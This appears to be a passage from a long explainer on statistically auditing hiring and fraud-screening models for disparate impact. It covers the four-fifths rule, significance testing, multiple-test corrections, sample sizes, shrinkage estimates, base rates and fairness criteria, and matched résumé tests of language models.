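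Morris and Lobsenz also found that both the z-test and a test of the ratio had low power at the 5% significance level. They suggested a more lenient level, a one-sided test for disadvantage to the minority, or both. A confidence interval uses the same data as a test, but its width shows how imprecise the estimate is when data are scarce.

### Flagging on the ratio, the test, both or either

An auditor who calculates both a ratio and a p-value still has to decide what counts as a flag. The ratio alone flags the small employer (0.60) and clears the large one (0.90). The z-test alone does the opposite. If the auditor flags an employer only when both tests do, neither employer is flagged, and if one test is enough, both are.

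The next table gives the probability that each policy flags a disparity against the minority. The figures for groups of 20 and 80 are close to exact. The z-test uses a threshold of 1.96 standard deviations.

| Minority and majority applicants | Underlying rates | Ratio alone | Test alone | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 | 50% and 50% | 19% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 20 and 80 | 35% and 50% | 66% | 22% | 22% | 66% |
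| 10,000 each | 50% and 50% | almost never | 2.5% | almost never | 2.5% |
| 10,000 each | 45% and 50% | almost never | almost always | almost never | almost always |
| 10,000 each | 35% and 50% | almost always | almost always | almost always | almost always |

When a flag requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference, the condition that is harder to meet decides the outcome. In small samples that condition is significance, since only a very large gap is significant, and such a gap nearly always puts the ratio below 0.8 as well. In large samples the ratio is harder to meet. Requiring both conditions therefore produces few false flags at any sample size, but it misses most real disparities in small groups and moderate ones in large groups. Flagging when either condition is met catches more of these disparities, but it also produces the ratio's false flags in small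 groups and flags differences in large groups that are too small to matter to most people.

The large employer would have selected 500 more minority applicants if it had selected them at the majority's rate, so ignoring a moderate disparity can affect many people. Whether a ratio of 0.90 makes that shortfall acceptable is a question of practical significance, which collecting more data would not resolve.

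The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), which monitored discrimination by federal contractors, adopted a graded version of the "both" policy in 2020. According to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases*, the office first required a gap of about two standard deviations. It was then "likely" to find the gap practically significant if the ratio was between 0.7 and 0.8, and "very likely" if the ratio was below 0.7. For low selection rates, it also considered the gap in percentage points and was unlikely to act if the gap was two points or less. It could depart from these scales in individual cases.

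*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) also required both a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96 in examining recommendations by the hiring-software vendor pymetrics. The paper presents this as the EEOC's standard, but it is stricter than the Uniform Guidelines, which do not always require both.

Another way to account for both the size of a disparity and chance is to test whether the underlying disparity exceeds a tolerance instead of zero. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, develop this idea for a group's difference from a target, such as the overall selection rate. Certifying a violation requires a low risk of a false accusation, so their certification test wrongly declares a violation at most 5% of the time in large samples, even when the true disparity equals the tolerance. Their early-warning screen accepts more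 false alarms near the tolerance in order to miss fewer violations.

With a tolerance of 0.8, certifying a violation would require a one-sided 95% upper limit for the impact ratio below 0.8. The small employer's upper limit is 1.08, which is above 1, so its data are not enough to certify any disadvantage to the minority. The large employer's limit is 0.92, which is low enough to certify a disadvantage but not a violation. If the ratio is used as a screen, the small employer's 0.60 might still justify asking for another year's figures.

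### Correcting for many tests

An auditor who tests 100 positions at the 5% level can expect about five significant results even if no position has an underlying disparity. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 100 results must be significant at the 0.05% level. This makes even one false alarm unlikely, but the auditor will also miss many real differences.

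The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags.

1. Sort the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Give the smallest a limit of 5%/m, the second smallest 2 × 5%/m, and so on up to 5% for the largest.
3. Find the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flag that result and every one with a smaller p-value.

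Bommasani and colleagues applied this correction to their findings on individual positions, excluding groups with fewer than 30 applicants who reported their race. The effect varied widely between groups.

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged without correction | Flagged with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
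| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Chance could account for a good part of the 46 positions, out of 748, that the uncorrected analysis flagged for Hispanic applicants. If the underlying rates had been equal everywhere, about 2.5% of comparisons, or 19, would have exceeded 1.96 standard deviations in the direction of disadvantage. The number would actually be higher, because the study compares each group with whichever group had the highest observed rate. For Black applicants, the uncorrected analysis flagged 136 of 772 positions, far more than expected by chance, and most were still flagged after the correction. A position that is no longer flagged may still have a real disparity, since the correction only raises the standard of evidence.

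Correcting for multiple comparisons can also change the conclusion of a much smaller audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) compared nine variants of a set of résumés with the originals. Three of the nine Fisher tests were significant before a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and none were afterwards. All the impact ratios were between 0.84 and 0.92, so the four-fifths rule flagged none of them. In *AgentFairBench*, by contrast, only one of 34 comparisons had a ratio below 0.8, at 0.77, and the separate significance test for that case remained significant after correction.

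An auditor can let false alarms exceed 5% of flags, and *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* suggests accepting 10% to 25% when missing a discriminatory policy would have serious consequences. One of the paper's three tests of an apartment complex's occupancy limits had a p-value of about 2.5%. That result was not significant under the Bonferroni limit of 1.7%, but it was significant when the tolerated share of false alarms was 8%.

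Corrections of this kind also have the weaknesses of the p-values they start from. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) and Tang and colleagues both propose ways to control the share of falsely flagged subgroups, but their guarantees hold as samples grow large and give little assurance for a subgroup of 15.

### Planning the sample size

Auditors who can collect data in advance can work out how much they need. For the four-fifths rule, one reasonable aim is to keep false flags against a given group near 5% when the underlying rates are equal. The threshold, ln 0.8 = −0.223, must then lie 1.645 standard deviations below zero, so the standard deviation of the log ratio can be at most 0.136. With n people in each group and a selection rate of p, this gives

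n ≈ 2(1 − p) / (p × 0.136²).

If two groups have the same underlying selection rate, keeping the four-fifths rule's chance of a false flag against a given group to about 5% takes about 110 people per group when that rate is 50%, and about 980 when it is 10%. If flags against either group count as errors, the figures rise to about 155 and 1,390. With 110 people per group and a 50% selection rate in the higher group, the rule would still miss an underlying ratio of 0.7 about one time in five.

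Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, start from the power of a significance test instead. If w is the share of the sample that comes from the first group, the total sample size is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ₁²/w + σ₂²/(1 − w)) / (τ − U)².

Here τ is the gap the auditor wants to detect and U is the largest gap the auditor would tolerate. For selection rates, each σ² is p(1 − p). The values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 give a 5% significance level and 80% power.

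An auditor needs a much larger sample to show that a model violates the four-fifths rule than to show that it treats groups differently. If the true rates are 35% and 50%, detecting any gap takes about 170 people in each group. When the higher rate is 50%, the four-fifths threshold is a gap of 10 percentage points. Showing that the gap exceeds this threshold takes nine times as many people, or about 1,500 in each group, because the true gap is only 5 points above the threshold but 15 points above zero.

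The formula also gives a larger total sample when the groups are unequal in size. If minority applicants make up a fifth of the sample, the same test with no tolerance needs about 100 of them and 400 majority applicants, a total of 500 instead of 340. An auditor who can choose the test cases should therefore sample the groups in proportion to their standard deviations, which here means almost equally. Employers rarely have that choice because they must work with whoever applied.

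### Bayesian and pooled estimates

An auditor who cannot get more data can add assumptions or information from elsewhere. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses a test based on the normal curve when each group has at least 30 selected and at least 30 rejected. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior (a statement of which rates are plausible before seeing the data) and updates it with the observed counts.

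The small employer has counts of 6 and 14, so the Bayesian method applies. With the paper's default prior, which favours no particular rate, the 95% interval for the minority's rate minus the majority's runs from about −39 to +5 percentage points. The interval includes zero, so the result does not count as a violation under this method. The same calculation gives a probability of about 94% that the minority's underlying rate is lower than the majority's, and about 78% that the ratio of the underlying rates is below 0.8. These probabilities are easier to interpret than a p-value, but they depend on the prior, and an auditor who thought large disparities were rare would get lower probabilities.

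In a test on data about criminal defendants, the paper split the records 20 times and retrained the model each time. For one small subgroup, a fixed threshold of 10 percentage points would have flagged a violation in roughly half the splits, while the new method gave the same answer in all of them. Consistency is an advantage, but a method that rarely detects anything in small groups will also be consistent.

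That method uses only the data from the audit in question. Other methods borrow strength, which means they use results from other groups or employers to improve the estimate for a small group. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes the two extremes. A naive estimate uses only each group's own data and varies a lot when the group is small. A pooled estimate gives every group the overall average, which is stable but ignores any difference between groups. Shrinkage estimates lie between the two and pull small groups further towards the average than large ones.

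In its simplest form, shrinkage moves a group's observed rate towards the overall rate and keeps a share

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

of the original distance. Here τ measures how much underlying rates usually differ between groups, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of the group's rate. The table applies this to the small employer, where the overall rate is 46%.

| Estimate | Minority rate | Majority rate | Ratio |
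|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 30% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Shrunk, τ = 10 percentage points | 39% | 49% | 0.79 |
| Shrunk, τ = 5 percentage points | 43% | 48% | 0.91 |
| Pooled | 46% | 46% | 1.00 |

Whether the employer passes the four-fifths rule thus depends on τ, which is hard to estimate from its own 100 applicants. Khodak and colleagues learn such values from the developer's other clients, who need to share only summary figures. Their model also has separate terms for each attribute and for combinations of attributes, so an estimate for women over 64 can draw on data about all women and all people over 64. On speech-recognition and tabular data, they found that information from even one additional client improved accuracy.

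More accurate estimates do not always give better verdicts. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that several shrinkage methods were substantially more accurate than separate estimates, but concluded that two of them need more work on measuring their uncertainty before people use them in practice. Shrinkage also makes a group that really is treated much worse than the others look better than it should, especially if the group is small.

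*Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) addresses part of this problem by measuring the uncertainty in the decision itself. It uses data from an earlier study of discrimination by US firms to decide which firms an agency should audit, given the cost of each audit. A shrinkage method, which helped to rank the firms by combining evidence across them, selected 35. Only 17 of these could confidently be placed in the best selection possible from the same data, which is the one an agency would make if it knew how discrimination was distributed across firms but still had only noisy evidence about each one.

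### Small employers and small groups

The main objection to requiring statistical significance is that it in effect exempts small employers. In the example with 20 minority and 80 majority applicants, the z-test fails to detect a difference between selection rates of 35% and 50% nearly four times in five. For the smallest groups, even total exclusion may not be significant, so an employer could treat every small group badly without ever failing a test.

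The objection is correct about the test, but the ratio is not a good substitute. In the previous section's example of 100 procedures, 20 of them with an underlying ratio of 0.7, the ratio alone gave about 13 correct flags and 15 false ones. Adding the z-test would leave about 4 correct flags and 2 false ones. Flags would then be more trustworthy, but 16 of the 20 real disparities would go unnoticed instead of 7. Fifteen false flags may be acceptable if a flag only leads someone to check the next batch of applicants, but probably not if it leads to a lawsuit or a change in who gets hired.

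A nonsignificant result need not end the inquiry. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing medical risk models, marks groups below a minimum size as too small instead of testing them, and reports how likely the audit was to detect a given difference. It does not treat a nonsignificant result from a weak test as evidence that no disparity exists. An auditor of hiring software could do the same by reporting "too few to tell" as a third verdict.

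The small employer could also wait and combine two years of data, which the Uniform Guidelines allow. If it selected at the same rates from another 20 minority and 80 majority applicants the following year, the combined gap would be 2.3 standard deviations, which is significant. Pooling works only if the selection procedure stays the same, and adding up the totals can mislead. If an employer hires half of all applicants one year and a tenth the next, and most minority applicants apply in the second year, the totals will show a gap even if both groups were hired at the same rate within each year. The Mantel–Haenszel method, which medical researchers use for the same problem, avoids this by comparing the groups within each year and then averaging the results.

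Pooling is most promising for software, because a vendor may supply the same model to many employers that each have too little data to test alone. If every client reports its counts, the vendor or a regulator can look for a disparity across all of them. A small firm that promotes three people once, on its manager's judgment, has no comparable data to pool, so an investigator would have to examine the individual decisions.

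## Mathematical analysis of differing base rates and cut-off scores

With enough data, the observed impact ratio is close to the underlying one, but an auditor can still misread it. The underlying ratio depends on the share of each group that has the property the classifier is meant to detect, the classifier's errors, and the cut-off score. Very different combinations of these can produce the same ratio.

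### How base rates and errors produce a selection rate

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of a group's qualified members whom it selects. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the unqualified members whom it selects. The first applies only to the qualified part of the group and the second only to the rest, so

selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate).

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 30% of those in A and 50% of those in B are qualified. The table shows how many people each of five hypothetical classifiers would select.

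| Classifier | Qualified A (of 300) | Unqualified A (of 700) | Qualified B (of 500) | Unqualified B (of 500) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 300 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Equal error rates (TPR 80%, FPR 10%) | 240 | 70 | 400 | 50 | 0.69 |
| Equal but higher error rates (TPR 80%, FPR 40%) | 240 | 280 | 400 | 200 | 0.87 |
| Careless with group A | 150 | 300 | 400 | 50 | 1.00 |
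| Strict with group B | 240 | 10 | 250 | 0 | 1.00 |

The two classifiers that make the fewest mistakes, none and 280, fail the four-fifths rule. The other three pass but make 640, 600 and 320 mistakes. The third classifier differs from the second only in selecting four times as many unqualified people from each group. It passes because group A has more unqualified members, so selecting more of them raises A's selection rate more than B's.

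The fourth classifier has a ratio of 1, although it selects only 50% of the qualified people in group A and 80% of those in group B. It also selects 43% of the unqualified people in group A, which raises that group's selection rate to match group B's. If an employer hired everyone the classifier selected, a third of the hires from group A would be qualified, compared with 89% of those from group B. The fifth classifier also has a ratio of 1, but it puts qualified people in group B at a disadvantage.

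An auditor who knows the base rates can sometimes use the ratio to prove that a classifier's error rates differ between groups. When a classifier has the same error rates in both groups and does better than random selection, its ratio lies between the ratio of the base rates (here 0.60) and 1. A ratio of 0.50 would therefore prove that the error rates differ, but a ratio of 0.69 or even 1 would not show whether they do.

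### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Computer scientists call equal selection rates demographic parity or statistical parity. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes it as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule, since it requires the ratio of selection rates to be exactly 1.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity. First, it allows a company to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another, as the fourth classifier does. They noted that this can happen unintentionally when a developer has little training data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect classifier whenever base rates differ. They proposed a standard called equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same TPR and FPR in every group. A weaker version,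 equal opportunity, requires only the same TPR, so that a qualified person has the same chance of being accepted in either group. The first three classifiers in the table satisfy equalized odds, and the last two satisfy neither standard.

No useful classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds when base rates differ. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives a short proof.

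1. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so only the base rates in the selection-rate formula differ.
2. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).
3. Demographic parity requires this product to be zero. Either the base rates are equal, or the TPR equals the FPR.

If the TPR equals the FPR, qualified people have no better chance than unqualified ones, and the employer might as well draw lots.

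Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applications. Of the 2,000 younger applicants, 10% would repay on time, as would 33% of the 6,000 more experienced workers. If the bank selects 70% of the reliable payers and 30% of the others in each group, it selects 34% of the younger applicants and 43% of the experienced ones. The ratio is 0.78, so the bank fails the four-fifths rule. The bank could lower both selection rates to 30% without losing any more reliable payers, but it would then select 26% of the unreliable younger applicants and only 10% of the unreliable experienced ones. Of the 600 younger applicants it selected, 140 would repay on time, compared with 1,400 of the 1,800 experienced ones. A lottery that picked 30% of each group would equalize selection rates both overall and among unreliable applicants, but it would turn away 70% of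 the people who would have repaid on time.

The proof concerns exact parity, but the four-fifths rule allows selection rates to differ somewhat. For example, a perfect classifier passes if the base rates are 40% and 50%. The conflict is unavoidable only when the base rates are further apart and the classifier is accurate.

Another possible standard is that every group should have the same share of qualified people among those selected, and the same share among those rejected. According to *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a classifier can meet both this standard and demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal.

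A test can violate equalized odds even when people of equal ability have the same chance of any given score, whichever group they belong to. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) showed that if the groups' average abilities differ, a single cut-off on such a test will generally produce different error rates in the two groups.

Suppose that barely qualified applicants pass the test 60% of the time and very well qualified ones pass 95% of the time. If half of group B's qualified members are very well qualified, but only a fifth of group A's are, the true positive rate is 78% in group B and 67% in group A. Yet equally able applicants have the same chance of passing, whichever group they belong to. To make the error rates equal, the employer would need a different cut-off for each group. Borsboom and colleagues say many people regard this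 as unfair, and it may be illegal. An auditor who replaced the four-fifths rule with equalized odds could therefore still flag an unbiased test.

### Moving the cut-off

The same scores can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on the cut-off. Suppose the scores in two groups follow normal curves with the same spread, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. De Corte and Lievens (2005), in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*, give the impact ratio as

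[1 − Φ(c)] / [1 − Φ(c − d)],

where d is the gap between the averages, c is the distance of the cut-off above the lower group's average, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Both c and d are in standard deviations.

| Cut-off | Higher group selected | Lower group selected | Impact ratio | Higher group rejected | Lower group rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the higher group's average | 84% | 69% | 0.82 | 16% | 31% |
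| At the higher group's average | 50% | 31% | 0.62 | 50% | 69% |
| 1 standard deviation above it | 16% | 7% | 0.42 | 84% | 93% |

The employer in the first row passes the rule, although it rejects members of the lower group almost twice as often. The ratio falls as the cut-off rises because a normal curve drops more steeply, in relative terms, the further above its average you go. Shifting the curve down by half a standard deviation therefore removes a larger share of the people who would have cleared a high cut-off than of those who would have cleared a low one.

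*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) tabulates the four-fifths ratio for many selection rates and gaps between two groups' average scores. With a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, an employer passes if it selects more than about 35% of the higher-scoring group. With a gap of 0.5, it must select about 81%, and with a gap of 1, about 96%. Meta-analyses have found a gap of about 1 between white and Black people's average scores on cognitive ability tests, according to De Corte and Lievens, though that figure does not show what causes the gap. An employer using such a test would therefore pass the rule only by selecting nearly everyone in the higher-scoring group.

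An employer can thus pass by lowering its cut-off, but Raghavan and Kim warn that this may achieve little if the scores also influence later decisions. Suppose the employer in the first row sends 84% and 69% of the two groups to the next stage, then hires the top scorers from the same ranking, who make up 16% and 7% of the groups' original applicants. The ratio is 0.82 for the first stage and 0.42 for the whole process. Raghavan and Kim also mention employers who use no cut-off, such as those who interview applicants in order of score until someone accepts an offer, and those who treat the score as one of many factors. If an auditor picks a cut-off to calculate a ratio for such an employer, the result describes a procedure the employer did not use.

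Employers sometimes try to shrink the gap itself by adding a second test on which the groups score alike. Sackett and colleagues found that their colleagues tended to overestimate how much this helps. If two tests have gaps d₁ and d₂ and a correlation of r, the gap in the combined score is

(d₁ + d₂) / √(2 + 2r).

For a test with a gap of 1 and an unrelated test with no gap, the formula gives a combined gap of 0.71, rather than the 0.5 many people would expect. For an employer that selects half of the higher-scoring group, adding the second test would raise the ratio from 0.32 to 0.48, which is still far below four-fifths.

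Because the ratio depends on the cut-off, one remedy is to report it at more than one cut-off. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) plots the ratio against the cut-off. *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) proposes measures that compare the groups' entire score distributions, such as the area between their cumulative curves. In the example above, that area is half a standard deviation wherever the employer sets the cut-off. The area is zero only if the selection rates are equal at every cut-off. This makes the measure harder to manipulate, but it also counts disparities at cut-offs that no employer would choose. A vendor's overall ratio has a related weakness because it can hide differences between jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics data.

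High cut-offs also worsen the sampling error described earlier. Sackett and colleagues describe 60 minority and 240 majority applicants competing for 30 places. Even if the groups' scores have the same distribution, the ratio falls below 0.8 in 24% of such pools. With 150 places, the figure would be about 6%. If the groups' mean scores differ by half a standard deviation, the underlying ratio for 30 places is about 0.39, but the observed ratio will still be 0.8 or higher in more than 10% of pools.

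### Fraud checks and other unfavourable outputs

Many classifiers select people for something unwelcome, such as a fraud investigation, and usually select only a few. Suppose an agency investigates the people with the highest risk scores, and the average scores of two groups are again half a standard deviation apart. If the agency investigates 1% of the lower-scoring group, it will investigate about 3.4% of the other group. Treating "not investigated" as the favourable outcome gives rates of 99% and 96.6% and an impact ratio of 0.98. The agency easily passes the four-fifths rule, although it investigates one group more than three times as often as the other.

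The same thing happened with the Boston hair tests. Dividing the investigation rates instead gives 0.29. This ratio is closer to what most people would want to know about a fraud model, since an investigation can disrupt someone's life, whereas being left alone is normal. But it depends on fewer cases, so chance affects it more.

Base rates remain a problem even when the right outcome is chosen. Bargh and colleagues discuss two Dutch examples. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for assessing discrimination requires checking whether each group's share of the people a profile selects matches its share of the population. An inquiry into checks on student grants used the same comparison. Bargh and colleagues prove that this standard is equivalent to demographic parity.

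Suppose 1% of one group and 3% of another commit fraud, and the agency investigates 5% of each group and catches every case. The investigation rates are equal, so the agency passes the four-fifths rule. But it investigates 4.0% of the innocent people in the first group and only 2.1% of those in the second. If its error rates were equal instead, the agency would investigate the second group more often and might fail the rule. Bargh and colleagues therefore advise looking for a difference in base rates before drawing conclusions from investigation rates, whether equal or unequal.

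### The ratio, the difference and the odds ratio

Auditors have other ways of comparing two selection rates. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, uses the impact ratio alongside the differences in selection rates and TPRs. Statisticians also use the odds ratio. A group's odds are the number selected divided by the number rejected, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. The table applies several measures to the normal score distributions whose means are half a standard deviation apart.

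| Higher group's selection rate | Impact ratio | Ratio of rejection rates (higher group's ÷ lower group's) | Difference in selection rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 0.82 | 0.51 | 15 points | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.72 | 19 points | 0.45 |
| 16% | 0.42 | 0.90 | 9 points | 0.38 |

The disparity is greatest at the highest cut-off, by a wide margin, when measured by the impact ratio, but at the lowest cut-off when measured by rejections. The difference in rates is largest at the middle cut-offs, and the odds ratio hardly changes.

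The impact ratio is so sensitive to the cut-off because the gap allowed under the four-fifths rule shrinks as selection rates fall. The lower rate can be 10 percentage points below a higher rate of 50%, but only 0.2 points below a higher rate of 1%. Feldman and colleagues show this geometrically, with one group's rate on each axis. Points with a ratio of 0.8 form a straight line through the origin, so this line converges with the line of equal rates as selection becomes rare. Points with a fixed difference form a line parallel to the line of equal rates.

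The difference in selection rates is the easiest measure to convert into numbers of people. For every 1,000 applicants from the lower group, 150 fewer are selected at the lowest cut-off than would be at the higher group's rate, about 190 fewer at the middle one and about 90 fewer at the highest. But the same difference can reflect very different relative rates. With a gap of two percentage points, the lower group's rate is a third of the higher group's when the higher rate is 3%, but about 98% of it when the higher rate is 90%.

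Of these measures, the odds ratio depends least on the cut-off. If the scores followed a logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal one, the odds ratio would be exactly the same at every cut-off. Counting rejections instead of selections inverts the ratio, from 0.42 to 2.4, but does not change the size of the disparity. However, people tend to misread odds ratios. In the first row, where the odds ratio is 0.42, members of the lower group have 82% of the higher group's chance of selection, not 42%. The 0.8 threshold is also unsuitable for odds ratios, since all three rows would fail it. Readers can calculate any of these measures if the auditor publishes both selection rates and the group sizes.

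### Two readings of a difference in base rates

If an employer has recorded 30% of group A and 50% of group B as good workers, a classifier that reproduces the records perfectly will have an impact ratio of 0.60. Whether the classifier is unfair depends on whether the records are accurate. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) contrasts two assumptions. Under "what you see is what you get", the records reflect reality and the classifier has picked up a real difference. Under "we're all equal", the groups are alike in what matters and structural bias has distorted the records.

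The second assumption fits the same figures. Suppose half of each group are good workers, but managers recognise every good worker in group B and only 60% of those in group A. The records will then show 50% good workers in group B and 30% in group A. Measured against the records, the classifier makes no mistakes in either group and satisfies equalized odds. In reality, it selects all the good workers in group B and only 60% of those in group A. This disparity can be detected from the impact ratio but not from error rates calculated against the records. Raghavan and Kim claimed this advantage for comparing selection rates.

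However, the ratio can reveal biased labels only if they make the selection rates unequal. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B are good workers, and managers recognise all the good workers in group B but only four-fifths of those in group A. The records then show 40% for both groups, and a classifier that selects at those rates has a ratio of 1, which gives no sign of the bias against group A.

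*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) considers criminal justice models that predict reoffending from arrest records. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the recorded reoffending rates will differ even if the true rates are equal, and a model trained on the records will reproduce the difference. The true rates usually can't be measured, so anyone judging the model has to make an assumption about them.

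The records can also be accurate and still reflect injustice. Fewer members of group A may be qualified because they went to worse schools or had less access to training. The classifier's predictions about individuals are then correct, and the ratio of 0.60 results from an inequality that the employer may have done nothing to create. Raghavan and Kim think the comparison is still useful because it leads people to ask whether the requirement reflects differences that matter for the job.

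*On the (im)possibility of fairness* argues that if people's records are accurate, equalising outcomes between groups treats individuals unfairly, but if structural bias has distorted the records, treating people with similar records alike perpetuates discrimination. Each assumption therefore supports a remedy that is wrong under the other. People who disagree about the classifier may be disagreeing about the facts, about who should bear the burden of past inequality, or about both.

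### Evidence that could separate the two readings

A larger sample of the same records would not settle the matter. Hardt and colleagues show a related limit with two imaginary worlds. In the first, a score combines a feature related to the outcome, such as financial activity, with a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In the second, the score uses only wealth, which directly determines whether people repay a loan but differs between the groups. The first score looks like profiling, while the second does not seem directly discriminatory.

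Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group membership, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution in the two worlds. With a cut-off of zero, the impact ratio is about 0.09 in both. Equalized odds, like any other test that uses only those three variables, also gives the same result in both. Even with access to the underlying features, an auditor could not tell the worlds apart without knowing what the features meant or what caused what.

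An auditor therefore needs evidence about how the labels came about. Bargh and colleagues regard loan repayment as objective enough for comparing error rates, but advise caution with records of past hiring decisions, which may contain the discrimination the auditor is looking for. For an employer, comparing managers' ratings with sales figures might show whether the managers undervalue one group, although sales also depend on which customers the managers assign to each employee.

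Raghavan and Kim suggest checking for differential prediction, where the best model for predicting the labels in one group differs greatly from the best model in another. In the example of the unfair managers, workers in group A would receive good ratings less often than workers in group B with the same experience and skills. This would be a warning sign but not proof, because the same line on a résumé may really mean different things in different groups. Auditors usually measure differential prediction with simple linear models, and researchers are still adapting it to more complex ones.

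The direction of the comparison can also change the conclusion. Borsboom and colleagues note that a formula based on the majority's test scores commonly overestimates how well minority members will perform. Some researchers take this as evidence that the test is biased in the minority's favour. But in the same data, minority members may have lower test scores than majority members who perform equally well, which suggests the opposite bias. Both patterns can occur together because test scores and performance are imperfectly related.

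Missing outcomes are a further difficulty. An agency finds fraud only among the people it investigates, just as an employer has no performance records for the applicants it rejects. If the agency has mostly investigated one group, its records will contain more fraud from that group even if the true rates are equal. Investigating a random sample of each group would give base rates that do not depend on the model's earlier choices, but it would require many investigations when fraud is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 1% and 2% at the 5% significance level, the agency would need to investigate about 2,300 people in each group, nearly all of them innocent. Random sampling also would not correct for investigators who judge the same irregularity more harshly in one group than in the other.

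## Controlled tests with constructed applicants

Real applicants differ in their qualifications, and the records of those differences may be biased or missing. An evaluator can avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. In a matched test, the evaluator writes a résumé, makes copies that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as a name, and submits each copy to the same model. If the model consistently gives some copies better results than others, differences in qualifications can't be the reason.

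### How a matched test works

Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.67.

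Software is easier to test than employers because a language model can start each session with no memory of the last, while an employer would notice the same résumé under forty names. *Prestige over merit* (2025) used this advantage to test for bias in academic peer review. The evaluator can therefore choose the sample size as well as the qualifications. At a 10% selection rate, a reliable ratio needs about 980 applicants per group, which few employers have but an evaluator can generate.

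The marker is usually a name. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used the 100 most popular names for each of four groups, and also tried a subtler marker, an award or organizational role at the end of the résumé. Names are imprecise markers because they also suggest social class and nationality. When *AgentFairBench* asked two models to judge names without a résumé, one model rated Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% of ratings and the other in 100%. Neither did so in more than 10% of ratings for Black or White names. A model that marks down Hispanic names may therefore be reacting to perceived immigration status.

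Early tests of language models were often small. In March 2024, Bloomberg reporters had GPT-3.5 rank résumés 1,000 times and found that it favoured some groups' names enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024). *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) used 32 names, four for each combination of race and gender. By October, University of Washington researchers (2024) had used 120 first names and noted that some earlier studies had relied on a single résumé or four job listings.

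Later tests are much larger, but their results differ. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a test of five models on about 361,000 fictitious résumés. The models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Gao and colleagues tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of résumés. The oldest, GPT-3.5, called back White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names, and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones. The two studies may not conflict, because Gao and colleagues' race comparison pools men and women and could hide a penalty that applies only to Black men.

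### Two tests that apply the 0.8 threshold

*AgentFairBench* comes close to the federal calculation. It gives each invented applicant six names, covering three racial groups and two genders, and asks the model whether to advance the applicant and what score out of 100 to give. Its only ratio below 0.8, the 0.77 mentioned earlier, came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which judged 24 applicants twice under each name. It advanced White men's names 50% of the time (24 of 48) and Black women's names 65% of the time (31 of 48).

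If Sonnet had advanced one more application with a White man's name, the ratio would have been 25/31, or 0.81, and the case would have passed. Even if all 48 decisions per group were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio would run from 0.54 to 1.10. The scores are stronger evidence of a difference, because one this consistent rarely arose by chance when the six scores were shuffled within each applicant's set (p = 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). However, in the four hiring cases where this test was significant, the highest and lowest group averages were less than three points apart.

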